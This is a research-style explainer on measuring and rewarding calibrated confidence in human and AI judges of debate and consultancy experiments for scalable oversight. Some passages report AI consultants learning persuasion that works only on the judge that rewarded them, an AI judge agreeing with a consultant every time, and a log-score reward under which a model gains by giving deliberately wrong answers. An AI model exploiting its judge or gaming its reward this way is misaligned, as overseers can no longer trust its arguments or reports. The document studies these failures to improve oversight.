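Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision instead. If developers will accept an AI system's answer only when the judge is at least 75% sure, an experimenter can let her answer or abstain and set the payments so that 75% is the threshold for answering. This is a simpler version of what Parrish and colleagues did, and it makes mistakes cost the judge more. By the formula at the start of this section, a judge who answers when her belief is ten points below the threshold loses 0.10(a + b) on average. That is ten cents if she gains 25 cents for a right answer and loses 75 cents for a wrong one. Under a Brier score worth $1 per point, a ten-point misreport costs one cent. However, the experimenter learns only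 whether her belief is above or below 75%, which is not enough to calculate a Brier score or draw a calibration curve.

The choice of method also determines which explanations an experimenter has to consider for the results. Judges who saw their payoffs in full and reported moderate confidence may have been hedging, in which case any difference in confidence between debate and consultancy may be larger than it looks. Unpaid judges who reported high confidence may have been posturing, and those who reported 50% may have stopped reading. If the payments and instructions changed together, the experimenter can't tell which one affected the reports. Randomly assigning judges to see the payoffs or not, as in Pittsburgh, would show whether seeing them distorts the reports.

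An experimenter can also measure some of the distortion directly by asking each judge a few questions with known probabilities, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn with eight red balls out of ten. Danz and colleagues mention earlier work by Offerman and others that used such questions to correct participants' other reports. If Nora reports 70% for the urn, her 70% for a debate may reflect a belief nearer 80%. This method would correct for hedging and confusion about the payment rule, but it would probably miss posturing, because nobody looks indecisive for reporting 80% for the urn.

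## How is confidence obtained from AI judges?

Many debate experiments use a language model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues used models as stand-ins for people in experiments that took about 5 million model calls. An AI judge has no use for a bonus, so experimenters can't pay it by a scoring rule. But they can read the probability it gave to each possible verdict, ask it the same question ten times without it remembering its earlier answers, or retrain it, none of which is possible with a person.

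### Four ways to get a number

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then draws one. To get *token confidence*, the experimenter shows the judge a debate, asks it to answer with only "A" or "B", and reads the probabilities of those two tokens. If "A" has 72% and "B" has 18%, with the rest spread over other tokens, the judge's confidence in A is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 80%.

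Token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence when the judge reasons in writing before it answers. Once the judge has written "so debater A is right", the answer token "A" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, say this effect inflated the token confidence of a model trained to reason.

*Stated confidence* is simpler, because the experimenter just asks for a number and doesn't need access to the model's internal probabilities, which many users can't see. But the numbers tend to be high and round. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Xiong and colleagues in which most stated confidence values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. It adds that calibration error fell when the model had to list several guesses with a probability for each.

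Jain and colleagues measured their AI rater's *sampled confidence*, the share of repeated runs that give the same verdict. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one. The share also measures only how repeatable the verdict is, so a judge that is misled by the same quotation every time will appear 100% confident.

The fourth route is to fit a correction using past verdicts that the experimenter knows to be right or wrong. *Temperature scaling*, for example, divides the logarithm of the judge's odds by a constant. If the constant is 2, a report of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). *Platt scaling* also allows a shift towards one answer. Another method is a *probe*, a small formula that uses the numbers inside the model as it finishes writing to predict whether the verdict is right.

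### How the routes compare

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse. Both cases have appeared in AI judges. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 choose between pairs of chatbot responses, and the average calibration error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Arnesen and colleagues got their best calibration from token probabilities, but only after retraining their judge.

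In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared three of the routes on judges that reasoned before choosing the better of two responses. For sampled confidence, they ran each judge ten times. They trained probes with the Brier score on a dataset called PPE and tested them on held-out PPE cases and two other benchmarks. The table gives the expected calibration error for two of the judges.

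| Test | Judge | Stated | Sampled | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, questions with a correct answer | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes did best on the first two tests and worst on RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the good result for stated confidence on RewardBench to this high accuracy, which can hide overconfidence. The low error there is therefore poor evidence that a judge's stated confidence will be usable on harder questions. JudgeBench is a better guide for oversight. Overconfidence on JudgeBench is widespread enough to be the main subject of *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tested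 14 models on it.

### A scoring rule in place of payment

A scoring rule can still shape an AI judge's reports through training, which adjusts the model's numerical settings to improve its score. Developers can use the rule as a *loss*. They score the model's probability on an example with a known answer, calculate how each setting affected the score, and change the settings slightly to improve it. They can also use the rule as a *reward* in reinforcement learning, where the model produces an answer and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

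The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose A is correct in 70% of the training questions that the model can't tell apart from this one, and the model answers A with probability p. Its expected reward rises with p, just as Nora's expected payment rose with her report under the linear scheme, so training pushes p towards 100% and the token probabilities become overconfident. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and describes a simple remedy, subtracting the model's probability for its own answer from the reward. An answer of A then earns 1 − p if it is right and −p if it is wrong. On average, this pushes p up or down in proportion to 0.7 − p, so p settles at 70%. The push is exactly half the slope of the original Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for both answers.

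Damani and colleagues applied the same idea to stated confidence. Their model wrote an answer and a confidence q, and its reward was 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier score of q. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating q = p. The log score would not work in place of the Brier score. With natural logarithms, a model whose best answer is 50% likely to be right expects a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets 0. By this calculation, deliberate errors earn a higher expected reward whenever the best available answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. A judge that reports a probability for one of two answers cannot gain from deliberate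 errors in this way, because knowing which answer is certainly wrong would also tell it which is right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had deleted some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty. The table compares their method with the ordinary reward. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

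| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Calibration error on six other datasets | Discrimination on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration error in the second row is what we would expect from a model that states 100% every time, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

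Two other papers vary this method. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a Brier score as a loss on the probabilities the model gives to each confidence number it could write, and proves that the loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) bases a Brier reward on the model's stated confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. All three methods trained models to answer questions, not to judge debates, though a judge's verdict can also be marked right or wrong against an answer key.

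### A judge trained on human verdicts

GPT-4-Turbo was the overconfident judge that Arnesen and colleagues had to retrain in 2024. It also agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A judge that agrees that often can be right at most 78% of the time, because even if it accepts every correct argument, it must also accept 44% of the wrong ones.

The tendency to agree has not disappeared with newer models. In the exchange under *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 always agreed with a consultant, the slightly newer Opus 4.6, on logic puzzles. The consultant chose its own answer and was right 60.8% of the time, so the judge was too. The experiment scored only verdicts, so it can't show whether the judge's confidence was any better.

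Arnesen and colleagues retrained GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The model learned to reproduce the human judge's verdict and confidence (from 50% to 100%). About a tenth of the human verdicts were wrong. For the consultancies from Khan and colleagues, the model saw only the first speech but had to match a judgment the person gave after the third. The retrained judge was still more accurate and better calibrated than the original on held-out debates and consultancies. Its token probabilities for the debaters' names also no longer clustered near 0% and 100%, as they had before retraining.

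They needed those intermediate probabilities because the judge's final confidence was the debater's reward. For each turn, the debater produced two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate after each one. If the judge's average final confidence in the debater's side was C₁ after one speech and C₂ after the other, training aimed to make the debater prefer the first speech with probability

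1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₁ − C₂)))

If a calibrated judge would end at 80% after one speech and 60% after the other, the formula gives a preference of about 80% for the better speech. An overconfident judge might report 99% and 97%, which gives a preference of only 53%, so the debater learns almost nothing from the comparison. When the evidence is balanced, overconfidence instead exaggerates small differences. Where a calibrated judge would report 55% and 45%, an overconfident one might report 95% and 5%, and the debater would learn that one speech was overwhelmingly better.

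The debater's reward is proportional to the judge's probability. Rewarding the judge this way would encourage it to misreport its confidence, but the debater isn't reporting a belief, so the reward doesn't make it less honest. Debaters trained with the logarithm of the judge's confidence won only 41% of debates against debaters trained with the confidence itself.

An advocate can still learn to exploit a particular judge when that judge is better calibrated. Arnesen and colleagues compared how often each of their trained models persuaded the retrained judge and an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation between the two sets of win rates was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that some of what the consultants learned worked only on the judge that had rewarded them.

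### The agent score difference

If developers use a judge's confidence as a reward, they need to know whether it favours advocates who tell the truth. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes the *agent score difference* to measure this.

1. Take a question with one correct and one wrong answer.
2. Have the AI system argue for the correct answer, and record the judge's probability for that answer.
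3. Start again, have the system argue for the wrong answer, and record the judge's probability for the wrong answer.
4. Subtract the logarithm of the second probability from the logarithm of the first.

In one example, the judge gives a truthful advocate's answer 80% and a lying advocate's answer 60%. The difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is −0.22 − (−0.51) = 0.29. The probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, because they come from separate runs. The judge sided with the advocate both times, so its accuracy was 50%, but the advocate still earned more by telling the truth.

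Accuracy can also be misleadingly high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge that accepted whatever answer the model chose to defend would be right more than 90% of the time. The judge's agent score difference would still be zero, because the model would score just as well by defending a wrong answer.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 such problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. They used a version based on the Brier score, which has a maximum of 2 and avoids infinite values. Four variants of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone scored 1.24, and four variants of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. The experiment was a small demonstration, so debate's lead over the judge alone is tentative, but its lead over consultancy is large.

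In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, this Brier version equals 4c − 2, where c is the judge's probability for the correct answer. A score of 1.42 therefore means that the judge assigned the correct answer an average probability of about 86%. Overconfidence can raise the score. A judge that is right 80% of the time scores 0.72 on average if it always reports 80% confidence, and 1.20 if it always reports 100%. The measure is meant to capture the average reward for truthful debaters, which does increase in this case, but a high score is not evidence that the judge's confidence is calibrated.

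The measure needs an answer key to identify the truthful advocate and a plausible wrong answer for the other advocate to defend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the wrong answers for this experiment. The measure also assumes that a model instructed to argue for a falsehood behaves much like one that would do so for its own reasons.

### Corrections and panels

A correction that works on one kind of question may fail on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with thirteen AI judges that stated the probability that another model's answer was correct. The test covered eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarization. The researchers fitted a correction on 24 cases from one task and applied it to another.

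The main group of eight small judges had an average Brier score of 0.414 before any correction, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50%. The table shows the scores after three corrections and how often each correction made a judge's score worse.

| Correction | Average Brier score | Made the score worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | 0.362 | 34% |
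| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 cases from the same task | 0.243 | 9% |

Sixteen labelled cases from the task being judged were more useful than 24 from a different task, but the average score was still barely better than 0.25. Four stronger judges started with better probabilities, so a poor adjustment could do more harm. Platt scaling fitted on another task made their scores worse in 55% of cases.

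Afrin and Shihab prove that no correction to a judge's confidence can be guaranteed to work on a new task without some labels from that task. Their proof uses a judge that gives the same probability to every case. Its verdicts might be right 25% or 75% of the time, and the unlabelled cases would look identical. Any corrected probability must therefore be at least 25 percentage points off in one of the two situations.

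Using several judges makes calibration harder because the right combined confidence depends on how much their errors overlap. If two judges each report 80% for A and their errors are independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second judge makes exactly the same errors as the first, the combined confidence should stay at 80%. Only labelled cases can show which is closer to the truth. The most flexible approach is to record how often A was right for every possible pattern of verdicts, but seven judges with two possible verdicts produce 128 patterns, and each needs enough labelled cases.

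Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared such tables with simpler methods, such as a weighted average of the judges' outputs followed by a correction. They used up to seven judges on four benchmarks and varied the number of human labels. The simpler methods had lower squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. Tables can do better when the right answer depends on the combination of verdicts. In artificial data where it depended on six judges' outputs jointly, the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. With as many human labels as most debate experiments could afford, the simpler methods seem better.

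### Does training reveal a belief or create one?

Paying Nora by a scoring rule can bring her report closer to her belief without changing the belief. Training an AI judge changes the system that produces the report, and may change whatever in it corresponds to a belief. Nora's best report is her own probability, while the model's is the share of correct answers among training cases it cannot tell apart.

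A scoring rule works better in one respect for AI judges trained on their average score than for people. Risk aversion or a wish to look decisive can distort the confidence a person reports, but the training introduces no similar distortion unless the labels contain it.

The results from Damani and colleagues suggest that training did some of both. On the six datasets outside its training, the model's discrimination was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 on familiar questions, while its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The model had evidently learned to use some general sign of whether an answer was right. But the way it converted that sign into a percentage seems to have been fitted to the training questions, where a given level of doubt went with a particular rate of error. Alternatively, the model may have reported its beliefs honestly on all the datasets, but with less accurate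 beliefs on the unfamiliar ones. The published figures can't separate these explanations, because nobody has measured the model's beliefs independently.

A probe leaves the judge unchanged, so it comes closer to measuring something already present in the judge. But it is also trained on labels, and on RewardBench the probes gave confidence estimates that were too low for judges that were usually right.

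The labels used to train a judge matter as much as the scoring rule. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge to match people's verdicts, so a reported confidence of 80% is closer to a prediction of what a human judge would conclude than to a probability that the answer is correct. A judge that imitated people perfectly would be fooled by any argument that reliably fools them. The imitation may also fail with unfamiliar advocates. The retrained judge sided with the first version of the team's consultant only 36% of the time, although the consultant was right half the time. The researchers suspect this happened because the judge had learned from transcripts of people and GPT-4-Turbo, while the consultant was a smaller model that was either less skilled or argued differently.

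## What happens to a scoring rule when the question never resolves?

Every payment and training reward described so far uses the correct answer. Suppose Nora now judges a debate about whether a city would have avoided a flood with a different drainage plan. Nobody will ever find out, so the experimenter can't calculate her Brier score, but might still hope for a payment that makes honesty her best choice.

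### Why the payment can't depend on the report alone

Suppose a question never resolves and a judge's payment depends only on her report. The payment for each report is then the same whatever she believes, so if one report pays more than the rest, it is her best choice whether her belief is 20% or 90%. If all reports pay the same, as under a flat fee, she earns the same whether or not she reports honestly. Likewise, a reward that depended only on an AI judge's report would train it to give the highest-reward number on every question.

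The experimenter could add a second variable z and pay f(r, z). Nora would then average the payment over the possible values of z, using her own probabilities for them. If those probabilities don't depend on what she believes about the flood, the same report is still best for every belief, so a coin toss would be useless as z. Nora has to think that the probabilities of z's values depend on whether the claim is true. The correct answer is the ideal choice for z. The substitutes are a check that happens only sometimes, an outcome that arrives late, a verdict from people expected to know more, and the reports of other judges.

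Many people will be honest for a flat fee, but as Lehmann points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a flat fee gives them no financial reason to put effort into working out what they believe.

### Checking a random share of the questions

Sometimes an experimenter can find the correct answer, but only at great expense. One solution is to collect all the reports, choose a share q of the questions at random, and pay by the scoring rule on those and a flat amount on the others. Nora's expected payment for a question is then

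q × (expected payment under the scoring rule) + (1 − q) × (flat amount)

This is a positive multiple of the original rule plus a constant, so it is still strictly proper. In Lehmann's example, experts have a reason to report honestly how likely each of ten scientific studies is to replicate, as long as there is some chance that somebody will repeat at least one of them.

The incentive to report honestly shrinks, though, when the experimenter checks fewer questions. At $5 per Brier point, reporting 90% for a belief of 70% costs Nora an average of 20 cents per question if the experimenter checks every question, and one cent if the experimenter checks one in 20. Raising the rate to $100 per point on the checked questions restores the average to 20 cents.

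In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed markets in which scientists would bet on disputed claims, and a similar device to pay for checking those claims. Suppose a market holds $10 and its rules allow an arbiter to take at most 10%, but the arbiter charges $5. In an "audit lottery", the market stakes its $10 on a gamble that pays $50, which at fair odds it wins one time in five. If it wins, every bet becomes worth five times as much, and 10% of the total covers the arbiter's fee. If it loses, the bets are worthless and nobody needs a ruling. Large, rare payments make risk aversion a bigger problem, but an experimenter can reduce that problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, as in the binarized scoring rule.

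How many questions to check depends on how much work judging takes. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) notes that if judging takes no effort, any checking rate above zero is enough for truthful reports. But in an earlier example, reading another round of debate cost Nora $1.25 of her time and improved her expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. At $100 per point, that improvement is worth $4 on a checked question, so she gains from reading the round only if the chance of a check is above 31%.

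### When the judge can guess what the experimenter will check

Nora's incentive to report honestly on a question depends on how likely she thinks that question is to be checked. Suppose the experimenter mixes 20 questions about published facts with 80 about values, and truthfully says that 20% of the questions will count for pay. Nora can tell which ones those are. She knows that a question such as whether a promise outweighs a duty won't be checked, so her pay for it doesn't depend on her answer. If she dislikes looking indecisive, she may report 90% on the values questions when her confidence is 70%, while still reporting honestly on the factual ones. The experimenter would see good calibration on the 20 factual questions and no sign of trouble with the other 80. Random checking therefore works only if the judge can't tell which questions the experimenter is able to check.

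Developers might also prefer to check only the answers they intend to act on. Suppose they check whenever the judge reports at least 90% confidence, paying $5 minus $5 times her Brier score, and pay a flat amount otherwise. If the flat amount is $5, even a judge who is 99% sure earns more on average by reporting 89% to avoid the check. If it is $4, a judge who is 80% sure gains by reporting 90%, which pays $4.15 on average. A flat amount of $4.55 would keep judges on the correct side of the threshold, but those below it would still have no reason to report 80% rather than 55%.

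*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022) describes another way to target checks, in programmes that ask people whether they and their neighbours are poor. An auditor investigates only when the answers conflict. The possibility of an audit can discourage false reports, and if everyone is truthful, no audits may be needed. But people who agree on a false story in advance will also avoid an audit.

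Another problem arises when one answer is easier to confirm than the other. Suppose Nora has to say whether a program written by an AI system contains a serious flaw. Ordinary use reveals half of all such flaws, while only one sound program in ten ever gets a proof that it is sound. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of a flaw, and the scoring rule applies only when somebody settles the matter, her best report is

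(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 68%

If a proper scoring rule pays a judge only when somebody settles whether a program has a flaw, she does best to report her probability of a flaw given that the matter is settled. Lehmann describes an extreme case, in which a manager asks an expert how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. The firm can pay her only if it survives, so she does best to report zero. Experts on global catastrophes have a similar reason to ignore the outcome in which nobody will be able to pay them.

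Questions of strategy often resolve only for the option someone chose. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, consider asking forecasters for the number of COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks, and for the number if it doesn't. A proper scoring rule could score whichever forecast applied. But governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are high, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might honestly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. The difference between her two forecasts would then not be her estimate of the mandate's effect. A debate judge whose score depends on the plan a company adopts has the same problem, because the choice of plan may be a sign of how the company is doing.

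### Answers that arrive late

If the answer will arrive in 20 years, the experimenter can store Nora's report and pay her then. At 5% interest, $100 in 20 years is worth about $38 today. If she also thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will be there to pay her, it is worth about $19. Both reductions apply equally to every report, so the rule is still proper, but at $100 per Brier point a misreport of 20 percentage points costs her only about 75 cents in today's money. To offset discounting, Hanson proposes having a bank hold the stakes and pay interest on them. This also gives some assurance that the money will be there, but Nora may die before she can collect it.

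Delay distorts a judge's report when one answer takes longer to arrive than the other. Suppose the question is whether trials will show within 20 years that a new drug works. A yes might come after two years, but a no takes the full 20. At 5% interest, a dollar is worth about 91 cents today if it arrives in two years and 38 cents if it arrives in 20, so being right about a yes is worth more to the judge. If she thinks a yes is 50% likely, her best report is 0.91/(0.91 + 0.38), or about 71%. The experimenter can prevent this by paying on the same date whatever the answer is.

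No payment schedule can make feedback on a judge's accuracy arrive sooner. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock, 2022) describes existential-risk forecasting as a field with slow feedback and few good early indicators of long-run outcomes. A judge who waits 20 years for the answer can't learn from her mistakes between debates, and researchers can't use her score to choose between oversight methods now.

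In Hanson's markets, people could sell their bets without waiting for the final answer. His example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. If Wegener had been able to bet on the theory, he or his children could have sold the bets at a profit once opinion began to shift. But that profit would have depended on other people's later opinions, so it would have rewarded Wegener for being right only if those opinions moved towards the truth.

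### Using a panel's verdict in place of the truth

An experimenter who can't wait can ask experts for a *proxy verdict* and score the judge against that. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study this approach for university courses where students grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant marks some of the essays. A student's reward depends on how closely she agrees with the assistant on those essays, and is constant on the others. Gao et al. assume the assistants are unbiased but make random errors. A proxy with such errors is usually good enough for grades, because a student's best guess at the assistant's mark is likely to be the mark she thinks the essay deserves.

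For probabilities, random errors are enough to distort the reports. Suppose Nora is 80% sure that a claim is true. She thinks the panel will say yes with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Her probability that the panel will say yes is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

A strictly proper rule pays her best for reporting her probability of the event that decides her score. That event is now the panel's verdict, so her best report is 60%. Her expected Brier score against the panel is 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.28 if she reports 80%. For any belief p, the best report with this panel is 0.2 + 0.5p.

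| Belief that the claim is true | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 55% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 100% | 70% |

The panel makes judges' reports differ by half as much as their beliefs. If debate raised judges' average belief in true claims from 60% to 80%, their reports would rise only from 50% to 60%. The panel can also reverse a verdict, since a judge who thinks yes is 55% likely would do best to report less than 50%.

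If the experimenter knows how often the panel errs, the distortion is reversible. Subtracting 0.2 from Nora's report and doubling the result gives back her 80%. The experimenter can instead correct the score, so that she has no reason to adjust her report in the first place. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes *surrogate scoring rules*, which use the error rates to make the average score equal to the one she would have got against the truth. Write B₁ for the Brier score of her report if the claim is true and B₀ for its score if the claim is false. With this panel, her corrected score is

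- 1.6B₁ − 0.6B₀ if the panel says yes
- 1.4B₀ − 0.4B₁ if the panel says no

If the claim is true, the panel says yes 70% of the time and Nora's score averages exactly B₁. If it is false, her score averages B₀. She therefore still does best on average by reporting 80%, but luck affects her score more than it would if she were scored against the truth. A report of 80% scores −0.32 if the panel says yes and 0.88 if it says no. Scored against the truth, the same report would get 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false.

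The correction assumes that Nora can't predict the panel's mistakes on a particular question. Suppose the panel reads the same debate as she does, and she notices that a crucial quotation is misleading. Her belief that the claim is true falls to 20%, but she expects the panel to miss the problem and say yes with probability 0.9. If she is scored directly against the panel, her best report is 90%. Under the surrogate rule it is 100%, because the rule assumes that even a true claim would get a yes less than 90% of the time. The panel therefore needs evidence beyond what the debaters chose to show the judge, or the scoring will penalize judges who notice a flaw that the panel misses.

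A well-informed panel can avoid the distortion by giving a probability instead of a yes or no. If the panel knows everything Nora knows and more, and she trusts it to be calibrated, she may expect its probability to differ from hers but not to be higher or lower on average, just as she can't expect the next round of debate to raise her confidence. If her score is the squared gap between her report and the panel's probability, an honest 80% is her best report. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) rely on a similar principle in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, using a forecaster with more information as a stand-in for the truth. They also note that a forecaster has a reason to hedge towards the belief they both started with if the better-informed forecaster won't see their evidence.

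### An answer key is also a proxy

Even an answer key is only one person's verdict. The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were predicting the marked answer, so they had to consider what the question writer had in mind and what mistakes the writer might have made. If the key is right 92.5% of the time, as the researchers estimated, and a judge is 95% sure of what happened in the story, the chance that the key agrees with her is

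0.95 × 0.925 + 0.05 × 0.075 ≈ 88%

In the human debates, 88% of verdicts with at least 95% confidence matched the answer key. Judges who ignored their instructions and reported their beliefs about the story could have looked overconfident when they were not. This probably explains only a little of the overconfidence, because the researchers attributed 13% of the wrong verdicts in these debates to a faulty question or answer.

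When a member of the public asks an AI system a question, there is no question writer to say what it means, so Michael and colleagues say that any ambiguity has to be settled by the user's situation, reasons for asking, values and goals. They warn that debaters might persuade a judge to accept a framing that leads to an answer against her own interests. Scoring her confidence in that answer would not reveal the problem.

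### What "70% confident" could mean

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) distinguishes cases where the truth is hard to access from cases where it doesn't exist. In other cases, the answer depends on what experts, or the judge herself, would conclude after careful thought. A judge who reported 70% would mean something different in each case.

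Whether the other drainage plan would have prevented the flood seems to have an answer, but nobody can find it out. If Nora is 70% confident that the plan would have worked, she should be indifferent between a prize she wins if it would have and a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of the same prize. Nobody can settle that bet, but she can still ask herself which she would choose. Some share of her 70% claims are true, so her calibration is also a matter of fact, though nobody can measure it.

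Now suppose she has to say whether an essay is well argued. One view is that a well-argued essay is one that competent readers would approve of after careful study. If so, 70% is her probability that they would approve, and a panel of such readers is no longer a proxy. With the earlier panel, a report of 60% would accurately state her belief. The experimenter still has to specify who the readers are and how they reach a verdict. If each of nine readers independently has a 70% chance of approving, a majority will approve about 90% of the time, so a judge could reasonably report either number unless the form specifies which one to report.

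Hanson suggests settling bets by the verdict of a knowledgeable and detached group, because most people expect opinions on factual questions to converge with enough evidence and study. He doubts this holds for questions such as the morality of abortion. Suppose the debate is about whether a doctor would be wrong to break a promise of secrecy to a patient in order to spare the patient's family distress, and Nora is 70% confident that the doctor would be wrong.

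If she is a *moral realist*, she thinks the claim is true or false whatever anyone believes about it, so her 70% is a probability in the same sense as for the flood. Realists can point out that people argue about morality as if they could be mistaken, and sometimes conclude that they were. Their opponents reply that people often still disagree after long reflection, and that there is no agreed way to tell which side is wrong.

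*Anti-realists* deny that there are moral facts of this independent kind. An *error theorist* thinks that people use moral claims to describe such facts, and that because there are none, no act is literally wrong. A judge certain of this view would have to report 0%, unless she took the question to be about something else, such as what most people's moral code forbids. Other anti-realists think that whether an act is wrong for Nora depends on what she would value after full reflection. Her 70% is then a prediction about herself. An experimenter could partly test it by asking her again in a month, though her values might have changed by then.

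*Expressivists* hold that calling an act wrong mainly expresses an attitude towards it, such as disapproval. On this view, a judge's 70% might stand for how strongly she disapproves or how settled her disapproval is. These can differ, because a person can be quite certain that a small lie was slightly wrong. Many expressivists accept that people can be unsure about moral questions and try to explain that uncertainty in terms of attitudes, so the number isn't necessarily meaningless to them.

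Some philosophers assign probabilities to moral claims to use in decisions. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that breaking the promise is permissible and would do some good, and a 30% chance that it is a wrong four times as serious as that good. If the good has a value of 1, the expected value of breaking the promise is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the doctor should keep the promise. The probability affects the decision even though nobody will ever score it. A common objection is that the calculation needs a single scale for comparing how much is at stake under different moral theories, and it isn't clear that one exists.

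The response form may also leave out part of what a judge believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that breaking the promise is wrong, a 20% chance that it is permissible, and a 20% chance that the question has no correct answer. If she has to divide 100% between "wrong" and "permissible" and keeps the same ratio between them, she will report 75% and 25%. Adding "no correct answer" as a third option would let her report all three probabilities.

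Scoring judges against a panel of ethicists would not solve these problems. For a moral realist, the panel's verdict is a proxy with unknown error rates, because estimating figures like the 0.7 and 0.2 in Nora's case requires moral questions with known answers. For a judge who is reporting what she herself would value on reflection, the verdict is at best evidence of that. If the experimenter pays both judges by the verdict, each does best to predict the panel, whatever she thinks about the promise. The experimenter could make the question match the payment by asking how likely it is that most of the panel would call the act wrong after a day's discussion. That question resolves, so a proper scoring rule works on it, but the judges' answers would be forecasts of what the ethicists will say.

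## Can judges be scored against one another instead of against the truth?

When the true answer is missing, other judges' reports are usually the easiest substitute, because an experiment with several judges per question already has them. *Peer scoring* pays each judge according to how her report compares with the others. Simply paying for agreement doesn't work. If Nora finds the case for the other drainage plan unconvincing but expects most judges to be convinced, she can expect to earn more by saying that she was convinced too.

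### Peer prediction

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed a better method for product reviews, called *peer prediction*. In a debate experiment, it would work as follows.

1. Each judge privately reports whether the debate convinced her that the claim is true.
2. The experimenter picks another judge to be Nora's reference judge.
3. From Nora's report, the experimenter calculates the probability that the reference judge was convinced.
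4. The experimenter scores that probability against the reference judge's actual report, using a strictly proper rule, and pays Nora the result.

Suppose half of all claims are true, and a debate convinces a judge 85% of the time if the claim is true and 45% if it is false (figures borrowed from Miller and colleagues' example). A convinced judge should then put the chance that another judge was convinced at 71%, and an unconvinced judge should put it at 54%. Both would say they were convinced if they were paid for agreeing, but under the log score each does better by being honest.

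| Nora's impression | Expected score if she says "convinced" | Expected score if she says "not convinced" |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced | −0.87 | −0.96 |
| Not convinced | −1.10 | −1.00 |

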